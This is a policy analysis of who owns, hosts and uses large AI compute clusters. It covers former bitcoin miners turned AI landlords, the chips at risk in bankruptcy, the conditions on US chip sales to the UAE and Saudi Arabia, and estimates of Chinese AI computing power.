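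Two other sites existed before they were used for AI. The Primer Desk describes Helios, a Texas site owned by the crypto company Galaxy, as a converted bitcoin mine. *Core Scientific Energizes 350MW, Secures 590MW CoreWeave Build for Early 2027 Completion* lists Marble, in North Carolina, as an expansion of an existing site, and Core Scientific's campuses in Oklahoma and Georgia as new. A regulator who looked only for old mines would therefore miss some of the sites that former miners are building.

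TeraWulf puts the cost of its data-centre projects at about $8.9 million per megawatt of IT power, and expects to pay $10 million to $12 million per megawatt at its next campus. These figures exclude the tenant's chips. Epoch AI's estimate for Denton, which includes chips, is $9.9 billion for 262 MW, or about $38 million per megawatt. A miner that wanted to own the chips would therefore have to raise roughly four times as much, which is probably the main reason so few have tried.

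### Landlords and chip owners

Core Scientific, Galaxy and TeraWulf lease buildings and power to tenants who bring their own chips. IREN buys the chips itself and sells Microsoft access to them, which makes it an owner and operator as well as a host.

| Former miner and site | Chip owner | Contract | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific, five campuses including Denton and Marble | CoreWeave | 590 MW | 485 MW earning rent on 30 September 2026 |
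| Galaxy, Helios | CoreWeave | 526 MW for 15 years | First 160,000 H100e projected for the end of June 2026 |
| TeraWulf, Lake Mariner (Fluidstack leases) | AI XPV Platform | About 378 MW for 10 years, $6.7 billion | 42 MW earning rent; another 84 MW switched on by early November 2026 |
| IREN, Childress, Texas | IREN | 200 MW for 5 years, $9.7 billion | First 50 MW accepted in August 2026 |

The prices reflect what each company supplies. Core Scientific's 485 MW brings in a little over $700 million a year, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026), or about $1.4 million per megawatt. The cloud company Fluidstack will pay TeraWulf about $1.8 million per megawatt a year. Microsoft will pay IREN about $9.7 million per megawatt a year because Microsoft is renting the chips too.

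The IREN contract covers four 50 MW sections. IREN (2026) announced in August that Microsoft had accepted the first, Horizon 1, and that the others would follow later in the year. In November the company pushed back a related revenue target from the end of 2026 to January, or possibly the end of February. 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)2027财年Q1电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's earnings call, says Microsoft asked for a different network design so that the site could serve the newest frontier models. "Serve" suggests Microsoft wants the chips for inference, but a better network could also make them more useful for training.

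IREN aims to have 1.2 GW of AI capacity in 2027, including power for cooling and other overheads. If two-thirds of that power reaches the chips, and the chips are like those in its Microsoft contract (reportedly 76,000 Nvidia GB300s), IREN would have about 0.8 million H100 equivalents, almost as many as CoreWeave owned at the end of 2025. A regulator would then have to add IREN to the list, though companies are often optimistic about their future capacity.

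### How much computing power the sites hold

In June 2026 Epoch AI published a table of past and projected capacity by site, in which Denton, Marble, Helios and Lake Mariner would together have about 0.76 million H100e by the end of October. Three of the four sites' figures were forecasts, and later information changes one of them noticeably.

| Site | June table, for the end of October | Updated estimate, early November |
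|---|---|---|
| Denton | 250,000 (projected) | 253,000 |
| Marble | 79,000 | 79,000 |
| Helios | 160,000 (projected) | 160,000 (still the projection) |
| Lake Mariner | 270,000 (projected) | 248,000 |
| Total | 759,000 | 740,000 |

Epoch AI now splits the Lake Mariner campus into two entries. One counts 72,000 H100e in buildings leased to Core42, a subsidiary of the Emirati company G42. The other, *Anthropic Lake Mariner*, gives 293,000 H100e for the Fluidstack buildings from 31 October, assuming that all of a building called CB4 was working by then. TeraWulf said in early November that tenants' equipment was running in only two of CB4's four halls. Counting half of CB4 lowers the Fluidstack figure to about 176,000 H100e.

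Even the Core42 figure may be a little high. Drone footage that Epoch AI commissioned in May showed no moving fans at the larger of the two Core42 buildings, which suggests that the building was not in use then.

These four sites do not include Core Scientific's other campuses or IREN. If all 485 MW at Core Scientific held the same mix of chips as Denton, the company would host about 470,000 H100e instead of the 332,000 at Denton and Marble. Adding roughly 48,000 at Horizon 1 would bring the total to a little over 0.9 million H100e.

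Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate for SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest single site, is 1.475 million H100e. The converted and newly built sites in this estimate together have less than two-thirds of that capacity. They also make up less than 5 per cent of the 20 million H100e that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025, and the world's stock has grown since.

About two-thirds of the 0.9 million belongs to CoreWeave. The rest is split among the owners at Lake Mariner and IREN.

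These sites are still large enough to matter for frontier training. The smaller Core42 building has 16 MW and about 20,000 H100e, just above the 19,000 H100e needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 operations, and Denton has 13 times as much. It would be a mistake for a rule to leave out former mines because they hold a small share of the world's chips.

### Lake Mariner from host to user

The Lake Mariner campus, on the site of a former coal plant beside Lake Ontario, is a good test of a rule on chip owners because it involves so many companies. In August 2025 Fluidstack signed three ten-year leases there for more than 360 MW, according to *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025), an announcement by its law firm, Cooley. Google guaranteed $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations, nearly half of the $6.7 billion in rent.

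Google had other interests in the deal. The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf, Fluidstack Expand AI Campus to 360 MW with Google’s $3.2B Backing* (2025) reports that Google received warrants, which are rights to buy TeraWulf shares, in return for its first $1.8 billion of support. Epoch AI believes the chips in the Fluidstack buildings are Google-designed TPUs and that Anthropic uses them.

| Company | Part in the Fluidstack buildings | What it could tell a regulator |
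|---|---|---|
| TeraWulf | Host | Who leases each building, since when, and how much power they use |
| Fluidstack | Tenant and probably operator | Which machines work together, and for which customer |
| AI XPV Platform | Chip owner, on Epoch AI's latest information | How many chips it owns and of what type |
| Anthropic | Likely user | What it trains or runs there |
| Google | Guarantor and chip designer | How many TPUs went to the site, and when it might have to pay the rent |

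A rule on owners would put the main duty on AI XPV Platform, which nobody would have listed a year earlier. Outsiders could easily have picked the wrong company, because Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* gave Fluidstack as the owner in July 2026, and the new entry named AI XPV Platform instead by late August. Epoch AI does not explain who controls AI XPV Platform. If the company exists mainly to hold the chips and borrow against them, it may have few staff who know how the chips are used, and the regulator would get much better answers from Fluidstack.

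A guarantor would not normally have to report anything, since it neither holds the chips nor runs them, but that could change if the tenant defaults. TeraWulf has since leased three buildings at its Justified campus in Kentucky directly to Anthropic, for 20 years and about $19 billion. If Anthropic defaulted after a lease had begun, Google, as guarantor, would have to either take over the lease or make a payment that reduced the debt. The guarantee ends if Anthropic obtains strong enough credit ratings.

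Google could therefore end up running a 401 MW campus at short notice. It is the largest owner of AI chips and would already be reporting to the regulator, so the campus would pass from one reporting company to another. The regulator would mainly need to know about the guarantee in advance.

The direct lease also removes a company from the chain. At Lake Mariner the regulator could compare what Fluidstack and Anthropic report. In Kentucky, Anthropic might be the tenant, operator and user at once, which would leave TeraWulf as the most useful independent source.

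### Debts and cancelled deals

Landlords have to borrow heavily before they collect much rent. According to Ehsan (2026), in *Core Scientific Is Quitting Bitcoin Mining*, Core Scientific has about $4.3 billion of long-term debt and collects all its data-centre rent from CoreWeave. It spent $985 million on construction and equipment in the third quarter of 2026. TeraWulf faces $4 billion to $4.5 billion in development costs in Kentucky, and Google's guarantee does not start until each building is finished.

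Investors have become nervous about the whole sector. CoreWeave's shares lost almost half their value in the month to 6 November 2026, despite a $104 billion order backlog. Cipher Digital's shares fell 18 per cent on 4 November, a few days before NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026) reported the company's first data-centre rent. Falling share prices are weak evidence that a company will fail, but they make it harder to raise money.

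Some deals have already fallen through or changed hands. CoreWeave agreed in 2025 to buy Core Scientific for $9 billion, which would have made it host, owner and operator at Denton, but the takeover collapsed. The Next Web's *Core Scientific pivots to AMD with 2.5GW AI data-centre pact* reports that Core Scientific then leased 529 MW to other tenants, with 377 MW going to the chipmaker AMD and 152 MW to unnamed specialist clouds. Revenue should start in 2027. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that TeraWulf agreed in July 2026 to sell its 50.1 per cent share of a 168 MW site in Texas that it had been building with Fluidstack.

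CoreWeave's failed takeover of Core Scientific probably made the list of owners longer, because CoreWeave might otherwise have filled the space itself. Core Scientific also remains independent, so it can check CoreWeave's reports against its own power records.

### What happens to the chips after a bankruptcy

According to Machine Brief's *Why Bitcoin Miners Are Pivoting to AI*, Core Scientific signed its deal with CoreWeave after emerging from Chapter 11, the US bankruptcy procedure that lets a company keep operating while it restructures its debts. If Core Scientific failed again, its creditors could take the buildings but not the chips, which belong to CoreWeave. The cluster would most likely remain the same under a new landlord.

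The failure of a chip owner would be more serious. If IREN went bankrupt, its creditors could sell its GPUs, perhaps in several lots. Horizon 1 has about 19,000 GPUs if the chips in the Microsoft contract are spread evenly. A buyer would need only 7,500 of those GPUs, or 40 per cent, to get 19,000 H100e. CoreWeave's holdings at the end of 2025 would make almost 45 lots of that size.

This would not necessarily happen, because chips earn much more in a working cluster with a paying customer than in crates. Lenders would therefore usually prefer to keep the cluster running or sell it whole. A buyer of loose chips would also need a building, a network and about 16 MW of power. Older chips are the most likely to be sold separately, because they earn the least rent.

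A sale by a US bankruptcy court is also fairly public. The main danger is that the reporting duty might lapse when the chips change hands, for instance if a lender repossessed 10,000 chips and did not think of itself as an AI company. The law could prevent this by passing the duty to anyone who takes possession, including a lender or a court-appointed trustee, and by requiring notice before a sale of 19,000 H100e or more. The regulator could then check the buyer before the chips moved.

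### How many names the sector adds

Specialist clouds are a more important source of new names than miners. They range in size from CoreWeave, which has signed contracts for 3.7 GW of power, about seven times the 526 MW planned at Helios, to companies with a few server rooms. Their customers are much less varied. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the likely user at Denton and Microsoft as the user at Helios. Microsoft is also IREN's customer at Childress, and it uses a site in Portugal where the specialist cloud Nscale owns the chips.

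A rule on users would therefore reach most of these clusters through companies already on its list. To cover the former mines where chips are already running, a rule on owners would have to add three companies, AI XPV Platform, Core42 and IREN, to a list that already includes CoreWeave. AMD and the unnamed clouds at Core Scientific's campuses may add several more owners in 2027, if they own the chips they put there.

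A regulator aiming at a few dozen operators could manage this number, but unnamed tenants are a bigger problem. The former miner Hut 8 signed a 15-year lease worth at least $9.8 billion for a campus in Texas and would describe its tenant only as a "high-investment-grade company", according to Bloomberg's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026). The regulator may well already cover this tenant, but the public cannot check.

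Hosts could solve much of this with little work. They know who their tenants are, so the law could require each host to name every tenant with more than about 16 MW of IT power for AI chips. Core Scientific would file the same few names every quarter, and the regulator would find out about a new specialist cloud when it signed a lease, often a year or more before its chips arrived.

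## The conditions on AI chip sales to the UAE and Saudi Arabia

Core42, which leases two buildings at Lake Mariner, belongs to G42, an Emirati company that is building a much larger cluster in Abu Dhabi. G42 and Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, both need the US government's permission to buy Nvidia's best chips. Their purchases are the fullest test so far of governing a few named buyers through licences and agreements. The two companies barely lengthen a regulator's list, but both are close to their governments, and terms are much harder to enforce on a foreign state than on an American company.

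### From a worldwide rule to a list of names

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set terms for AI chip sales to most of the world, including import limits and larger allowances for secure operators. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes it as a tiered, worldwide licensing system. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

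Two days later President Trump was in Abu Dhabi for the unveiling of a planned 5 GW AI campus. G42 would build it and operate it with several American companies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The United States made a separate agreement with Saudi Arabia. These deals with individual governments replaced a single rule that had published limits, and outsiders know the terms of the deals mainly from press releases and leaks.

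The U.S. Department of Commerce licensed Microsoft, Oracle and other American companies to use advanced chips in the UAE before it approved any Emirati buyer (Hawkins, *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*). It approved sales to G42 and Humain on 19 November 2025 (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). Each company may buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

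Commerce was probably counting single GPUs when it set the allowance at 35,000 GB300s. Business Recorder valued 35,000 chips at about $1 billion, or roughly $29,000 each, which is slightly less than a single H100 cost in 2025. At 2.53 H100e each, 35,000 GPUs equal about 88,000 H100e. Running at 34 per cent of peak speed, they could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 97 days. If "GB300" meant the two-GPU unit, the allowance would be twice as large.

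Both companies planned to buy more chips than the approvals allowed. Humain said on the day of the approval that it intended to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, 17 times its allowance. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), a memo in favour of the sales, called 35,000 chips modest next to the 500,000 or so that a gigawatt can power. It argued that the approvals mattered more for creating a legal route to much larger sales than for the number of chips they allowed.

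### The July 2026 rule

Since 10 July 2026, sellers have no longer needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to the Emirati government, G42, Core42 or eight American companies operating in the country: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The final rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), sets no limit on how many chips they can buy. The Commerce Department also said it would look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm.

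Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* explains that Commerce has to approve each recipient by name. Some press coverage wrongly described the change as the end of licensing for the whole country. A company that is not on the approved list can ask to be added, and the Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

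G42 and Core42 are on the list only until 6 April 2027, unless Commerce gives notice otherwise. They will have to apply again if they have not become "U.S. companies" by then. The American companies and the Emirati government have no such deadline.

The rule moved the UAE into a group of countries made up mostly of NATO members and other allies, but Saudi Arabia is not in that group (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Humain therefore still has to apply for licences. In September it was trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion for data centres and said its plans for more than 6 GW were on schedule (Al-Eqtisadiah, 2026, *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب*).

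Commerce changed the law again on 19 November 2026. It formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, 18 months after it had stopped enforcing it, and added the licence requirement for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote that rule. (The Bureau, or BIS, is the part of Commerce that runs export controls.)

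### Stargate UAE

The first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus is Stargate UAE, a planned 1 GW cluster that will cost about $30 billion. Epoch AI lists G42 as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user.

| Date | H100e at Stargate UAE | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 0 | Observed |
| December 2026 | 250,000 | Projected in June 2026 |
| January 2028 | 2,000,000 | Projected in June 2026 |

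Epoch AI projects that the site will have about a quarter of Abilene's present computing capacity this month and twice that of Abilene in 2028, which is nearly as much as Meta owned in total at the end of 2025. The site's computing capacity would grow eightfold while its planned power grew fivefold, from 200 MW to 1 GW, so Epoch AI must expect the later buildings to use more efficient chips.

The November 2025 authorisation would have covered only about a third of the 250,000 H100e, so G42 needed either more licences or the July rule to fill even the first 200 MW. Commerce has stated how many chips it authorised, but not how many arrived.

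The first 200 MW may be slightly late. In June the companies expected to open this phase before the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). On 26 October, with little more than two months left, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still gave 2026 as the expected date.

The rest of the campus may look very different from the original plan, because the Gulf has been at war since February. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of the site. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). They said the first phase would probably go ahead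 with added protection, while the other 4 GW would be spread around the country, some of it underground. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

Dispersing the chips would help protect them from missiles but make them harder to govern. Inspectors would have to visit several sites instead of one. Outsiders who rely on satellite images would also see much less. An underground data centre still has to release its heat, but one set of cooling towers might serve several halls that nobody can count from above. After a missile strike, a dishonest owner could also claim that missing chips had been destroyed.

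### The conditions one by one

The Commerce Department has published a few of the conditions in full, but for most of the others it has disclosed only that they exist.

| Condition | What is known | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Security standards | G42 and Humain must meet "rigorous" requirements | Existence published, contents unknown |
| Reporting | Both companies must report to Commerce | Existence published, contents and frequency unknown |
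| Computing for Chinese companies | A licence is necessary above a fairly low limit | Published |
| Ties with China | The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties; G42 promised to divest from Huawei | Reported |
| Chinese equipment in Saudi Arabia | Humain promised not to buy from Huawei | Public pledge |
| Customers of the Abu Dhabi campus | US hyperscalers and approved cloud companies | Published, approval criteria unknown |
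| American operators | G42 runs the campus with US partners | Published, division of control unknown |
| American status | G42 and Core42 must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or reapply | Published, meaning unclear |
| Matching investment | The UAE must match its AI spending with spending in the US | Published, amount and deadline unknown |
| Inspections | BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE | Published, rights of access unknown |
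| Location checks | Commerce's public statements mention none | Unknown |

**Security and reporting.** G42 says its chips will operate under its own compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, which it describes as approved under Commerce guidelines. AI Spectrum India's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports* carries the company's statement, but the system's name and the claim of approval provide very little information about who can enter the building or read the logs. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company had to satisfy "very strict conditions" for its chips in the UAE, so demanding terms may well exist.

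The July rule makes the future of the security and reporting requirements uncertain. Commerce attached them to its November 2025 approvals, and they presumably still apply to chips that G42 bought under those approvals. The Federal Register entries for G42 and Core42 list no such requirements for chips bought since. The unpublished parts of the agreement between the two governments may include them. If they do not, G42's newest and most numerous chips could be under weaker terms than its first 35,000.

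The clearest condition concerns **Chinese customers**. A place on the July list does not override the export rules on forbidden uses and users. Covington explains that sellers still need a licence for chips going to a company headquartered in China, or for training models for Chinese parties if the models have certain military or weapons uses. The November 2026 rule on remote access is in the same part of the regulations, so it should bind G42 too.

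The rule's limit on unlicensed computing for Chinese companies, about 760 H100s, equals 0.3 per cent of Stargate UAE's first phase. Morrison Foerster points out that the rule also applies if an owner changes the use of its chips after buying them, even if the owner was not a party to the original sale. On paper, this bars G42 from filling its racks for OpenAI and later turning a few thousand chips over to a Chinese tenant.

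In its 2025 announcement, Commerce reserved the campus's computing power for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers" and promised stricter checks on customers' identities. It did not specify who approves the cloud providers or whether G42 can approve itself. Who operates the cluster matters more. Oracle, which is under US law, can see which jobs are running and stop them if its staff run the cluster, but it may be able to do neither if it only supplies software and advice.

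The July rule does not explain what would make G42 a "U.S. company". Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors. A minority sale would change little, because Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company. Registering the parent company in Delaware would also change little, although it would give American courts jurisdiction over it. American majority ownership would change much more, but the chips would still be in Abu Dhabi.

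**Matching investment.** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) says the UAE has reaffirmed its commitment to match what it builds at home with investment in American AI infrastructure. The release does not say whether the match is measured in dollars, megawatts or chips. Core42's buildings at Lake Mariner hold about 72,000 H100e. If they count towards the commitment, they would match 29 per cent of the first phase in Abu Dhabi. Al Otaiba's *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025) describes the UAE's American investments as part of a long-term strategy, so the country might have made some of them without any condition.

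**Inspections and location checks.** An export control officer in the country helps, but one officer cannot monitor a gigawatt of chips as well as the rest of the trade through a major shipping hub. Commerce has not said whether officers can visit Stargate UAE without warning or check serial numbers. The Chip Security Act would require some form of location security for exported chips, but Nvidia's own tracking software may reach G42 and Humain sooner.

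### What supporters and critics expect

Supporters think the sales bring large buyers under American rules that they could otherwise avoid. The Middle East Institute argues that the sales keep the Gulf tied to American technology, give US companies a secure base for serving Asia and Africa, and encourage other countries to choose American suppliers over Chinese ones. Talal Al Kaissi, who has an obvious interest as Core42's chief executive, defended the July rule as good for AI security and called some of the commentary on it inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

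The supporters' best evidence is that G42 made large concessions to get American chips before it received any of its own. It promised American lawmakers that it would stop buying Chinese equipment and sell its stakes in Chinese companies. Its promise to drop Huawei cleared the way for Microsoft to invest $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, and Smith took a seat on G42's board. This shows how much influence Washington has over a buyer that is still waiting, but not how much it keeps after the chips arrive.

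Critics worry most about China. Hawkins reported that some officials in the Trump administration feared the Gulf states' ties with Beijing could let chips or AI systems help China's military. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, describes a fear that G42 could rent its computing power to China. Renting is a more realistic danger than smuggling at a site like Stargate UAE, since a tenant in another country can use the chips without moving them. The November rule now addresses renting directly, but enforcing it requires finding out who the tenants are.

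Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, also objects on political grounds, saying that the royal behind G42 and MGX secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. MGX also used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the exchange Binance, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), and Warren has called for the Commerce Secretary to testify about the rule. These reported ties give people a reason to doubt that this administration would punish G42 if someone diverted chips, though they don't show that anyone has.

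Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy raise a broader objection to hosting the chips in authoritarian states, which they warn are more likely to hide failures, making accidents with powerful AI more likely. But their model of data-centre economics ranks the UAE alongside the United States as the most attractive place to build, mainly because large projects there are quick. An 18-month delay because of the war would drop the UAE only to fourth. American companies will probably keep wanting to build there, and will not welcome it if the US government cuts off chip sales to their Emirati hosts.

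### Enforcing terms on a sovereign owner

Licensing works well before delivery because chips can't ship until officials approve the sale, so officials who are unsure about an application can wait. With an approved list, chips keep shipping until officials decide to stop them. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the July rule left no more room for debate within the administration about companies like G42. Those debates delayed sales, but they also meant that someone reviewed each one.

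After delivery, Washington has three main ways to respond to a broken promise.

The US government can refuse to allow more chip sales. The November rule relies on this threat, since data centres that already serve Chinese companies and miss its licensing deadline will "face future export restrictions". The threat is strong now because seven-eighths of Stargate UAE's planned capacity is due after this month. It will be weaker in 2028 if the site then holds 2 million H100e and G42 has most of what it wanted. A refusal would still keep G42 from staying at the frontier, because new chips improve so quickly, but it would do much less to stop a training run of a fixed size. At 34 per cent of peak speed, and if the network allowed it, 2 million H100e could repeat Grok 4's training in a little over four days.

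The US government can act against the American partners. OpenAI and Oracle have to obey US law wherever they work, so the government could order OpenAI to leave the site or Oracle to stop supporting it. G42 would lose its main customer and perhaps the people who know how to run the cluster, but it would keep the chips.

The US government can also act against Emirati assets in the United States. The matching investments may be more useful here than they look, because American courts can more easily reach a data centre in Texas or New York than one in Abu Dhabi. If G42 does build as much in America as at home, it will have a lot to lose. But this would be an extreme step against an ally, and Commerce has not said that the investments are meant as security.

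None of these lets a US inspector with a court order walk in, as one can at Abilene. Emirati officials would have to cooperate, and the official in charge of national security also controls the company. Inspecting the Emirati government's own chips would be even harder. The July list includes the UAE's defence ministry and armed forces, and officials are considering putting facilities with military data inside mountains. A foreign inspector seems very unlikely to get regular access to those.

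The US government would also have to be willing to enforce the terms. The July rule based the UAE's new status partly on its export controls, but also on its help in the war against Iran and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States. A president who discovered a breach at Stargate UAE would have to weigh enforcement against the risk to air bases and investment. OpenAI may also have reasons to avoid a dispute. It signed a series of agreements in Abu Dhabi this autumn, and funds from the region were reportedly discussing joining its next financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026).

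The Gulf sales suggest that targeted regulation would have few enough owners to cover, but that its legal reach over some of them could be limited. Regulators easily identified the buyers because each cluster was so large that it needed a deal between governments. They could also attach conditions to the sales. Holding a sovereign owner to those conditions for the working life of the chips is much harder, and a rule that depends on doing so needs an independent way to check how the chips are used.

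### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Commerce has not published the text of the conditions, which is the most basic document missing from the public record. The Middle East Institute wants it to publish the security and reporting requirements so that companies can plan their investments, and critics of the sales would also want to see them. Commerce could remove details that would help a thief and still disclose how often G42 reports, who checks the reports and whether the terms apply to chips bought since July.

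Four figures, published every quarter for each large site, would then show whether the terms were working:

- the number of chips of each type that sellers had shipped, and the number that inspectors had found in place
- the number of inspections, and how many came without warning
- the share of computing power that each large customer used, with the country of its headquarters
- the amount of computing power that the records could not explain

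The share of chips missing from the records would have to be very small. If the records for Stargate UAE's first phase were 99 per cent complete, they would omit 2,500 H100e, over three times what a data centre can supply to Chinese companies without a licence. With a total of 2 million H100e, the same 1 per cent gap would be 20,000 H100e, enough to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days.

Even perfect reports would not show what happens after a violation. The best evidence would be a case in which Commerce found a breach and stopped shipments until the owner fixed it. Without such a case, the closest test is the deadline of 6 April 2027. If G42 has not become an American company in any meaningful sense by then, and Commerce renews its approval without publishing a reason, other buyers will conclude that the conditions are negotiable. Humain is a useful comparison because Commerce can still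 attach new terms each time Humain applies for a licence. If Saudi Arabia discloses more about its chips than the UAE does, that would be a good argument for continuing to require licences for sovereign buyers.

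## Chinese operators and the limits of US reach

G42 and Humain accept American conditions because they want American chips. Huawei makes its own, so Washington has much less to withhold from it. Rules that applied only to operators outside China could cover nearly all of the world's largest AI sites without placing any duty on Huawei, Alibaba or ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

### How much Chinese companies own

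Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025, and that China's share has been falling. Their total is a little over 1 million H100e, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers owns. About 400,000 H100e of that total comes from legal purchases from Nvidia since 2022. Most of the rest comes from Huawei, which has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power.

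China's 5 per cent share excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025. Including them would raise China's share to more than 8 per cent. At the top of the estimated range, 1.6 million, the share would be about 13 per cent, slightly more than Meta's.

Customs records offer some evidence of chip smuggling to China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though countries can also record goods in transit differently.

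Public data are enough to identify the main Chinese owners but not to rank them. Epoch AI puts all mainland buyers in one category. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, comes closest to a ranking. It covers five main tenants of Chinese data centres: ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. SemiAnalysis estimates that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of the country's data-centre capacity, nearly all of it rented. Such tenants usually install their own servers, so ByteDance may well own more AI chips than any other Chinese company. But the estimate also includes buildings full of ordinary servers, and ByteDance is private, so it publishes no accounts that would settle the question.

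State-owned telecom carriers own another third of the capacity. These carriers and the five tenants together would add fewer than ten names to a regulator's list. Even the full 60 or so operators that SemiAnalysis tracks would be manageable for a government that had power over them.

### Horinger and Zhangbei

The best-studied Chinese site is Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI estimated its size. Satellite images show nearly identical three-storey buildings in three zones. The researchers excluded the northern zone because its roofs have too few cooling towers for AI chips. Four buildings in the other zones have enough cooling for 286 MW of computing equipment. Three of them were running by August 2026, which the researchers inferred partly from the coloured smear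 that a moving fan leaves in a satellite image.

Epoch AI then assumed that the racks were about 76 per cent full, the reported rate for the area, and that they held the chips Huawei had been selling four months earlier. That gives about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Each 910C counts as about 0.76 H100e, so the site has roughly 81,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

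Cottier and Bye put this at 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. Epoch AI's later, higher estimate for Colossus 2 lowers the figure to between 5 and 6 per cent. Horinger also has much less computing capacity per megawatt of IT power, at about 480 H100e compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2.

It is unclear whether Alibaba's Zhangbei site is larger than Horinger. Epoch AI's June 2026 figure was 130,000 H100e, double the previous autumn's, but Globaia's later copy gives 32,000, which now looks more plausible. After a broad search, Cottier and Bye named only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and Zhangbei was not one of them. They named Huawei's Wuhu site and one at Bayin Ulanqab belonging to the data-centre landlord VNET. Even Wuhu is doubtful, since Epoch AI currently estimates it at 53,000 H100e.

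If Bayin Ulanqab is about the size of Horinger, the three sites together have roughly 215,000 H100e, about a fifth of what Chinese companies had legally bought by the end of 2025. Most of China's AI chips are therefore in places that outsiders have not identified or measured, and ownership of large clusters could be more or less concentrated than these sites suggest.

Chinese companies plan much bigger sites. Gerke, in *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, reports that the AI developer DeepSeek is planning a gigawatt-scale cluster of Huawei chips. But its power is a misleading guide to its computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that a new building with the same type of chip will add 37,000 H100e and 135 MW in early 2028. At that ratio, a gigawatt of IT power would support about 270,000 H100e, less than a fifth of what Colossus 2 has now.

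### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies also use chips they do not own, in countries where Nvidia can sell more freely. Nobody has published a reliable total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper figure mostly reflects missing data, since it is the 16 million H100e attributed to American cloud providers minus what American laboratories rent. The *South China Morning Post*, as relayed by the Russian site ServerNews in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), gives a narrower estimate of about 1 million H100e in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If the estimate for 2026 is right, Chinese companies rent about as much computing power abroad as they had legally bought by the end of 2025.

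Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of about 84,000 H100e at a data centre on the Indonesian island of Batam, slightly more than Huawei has at Horinger. It doesn't name a user for the site, but it says that Oracle rents AI computing power to Chinese customers, reportedly at sites outside China, and it names ByteDance as a customer. This makes Chinese use of the Batam site plausible but doesn't prove it.

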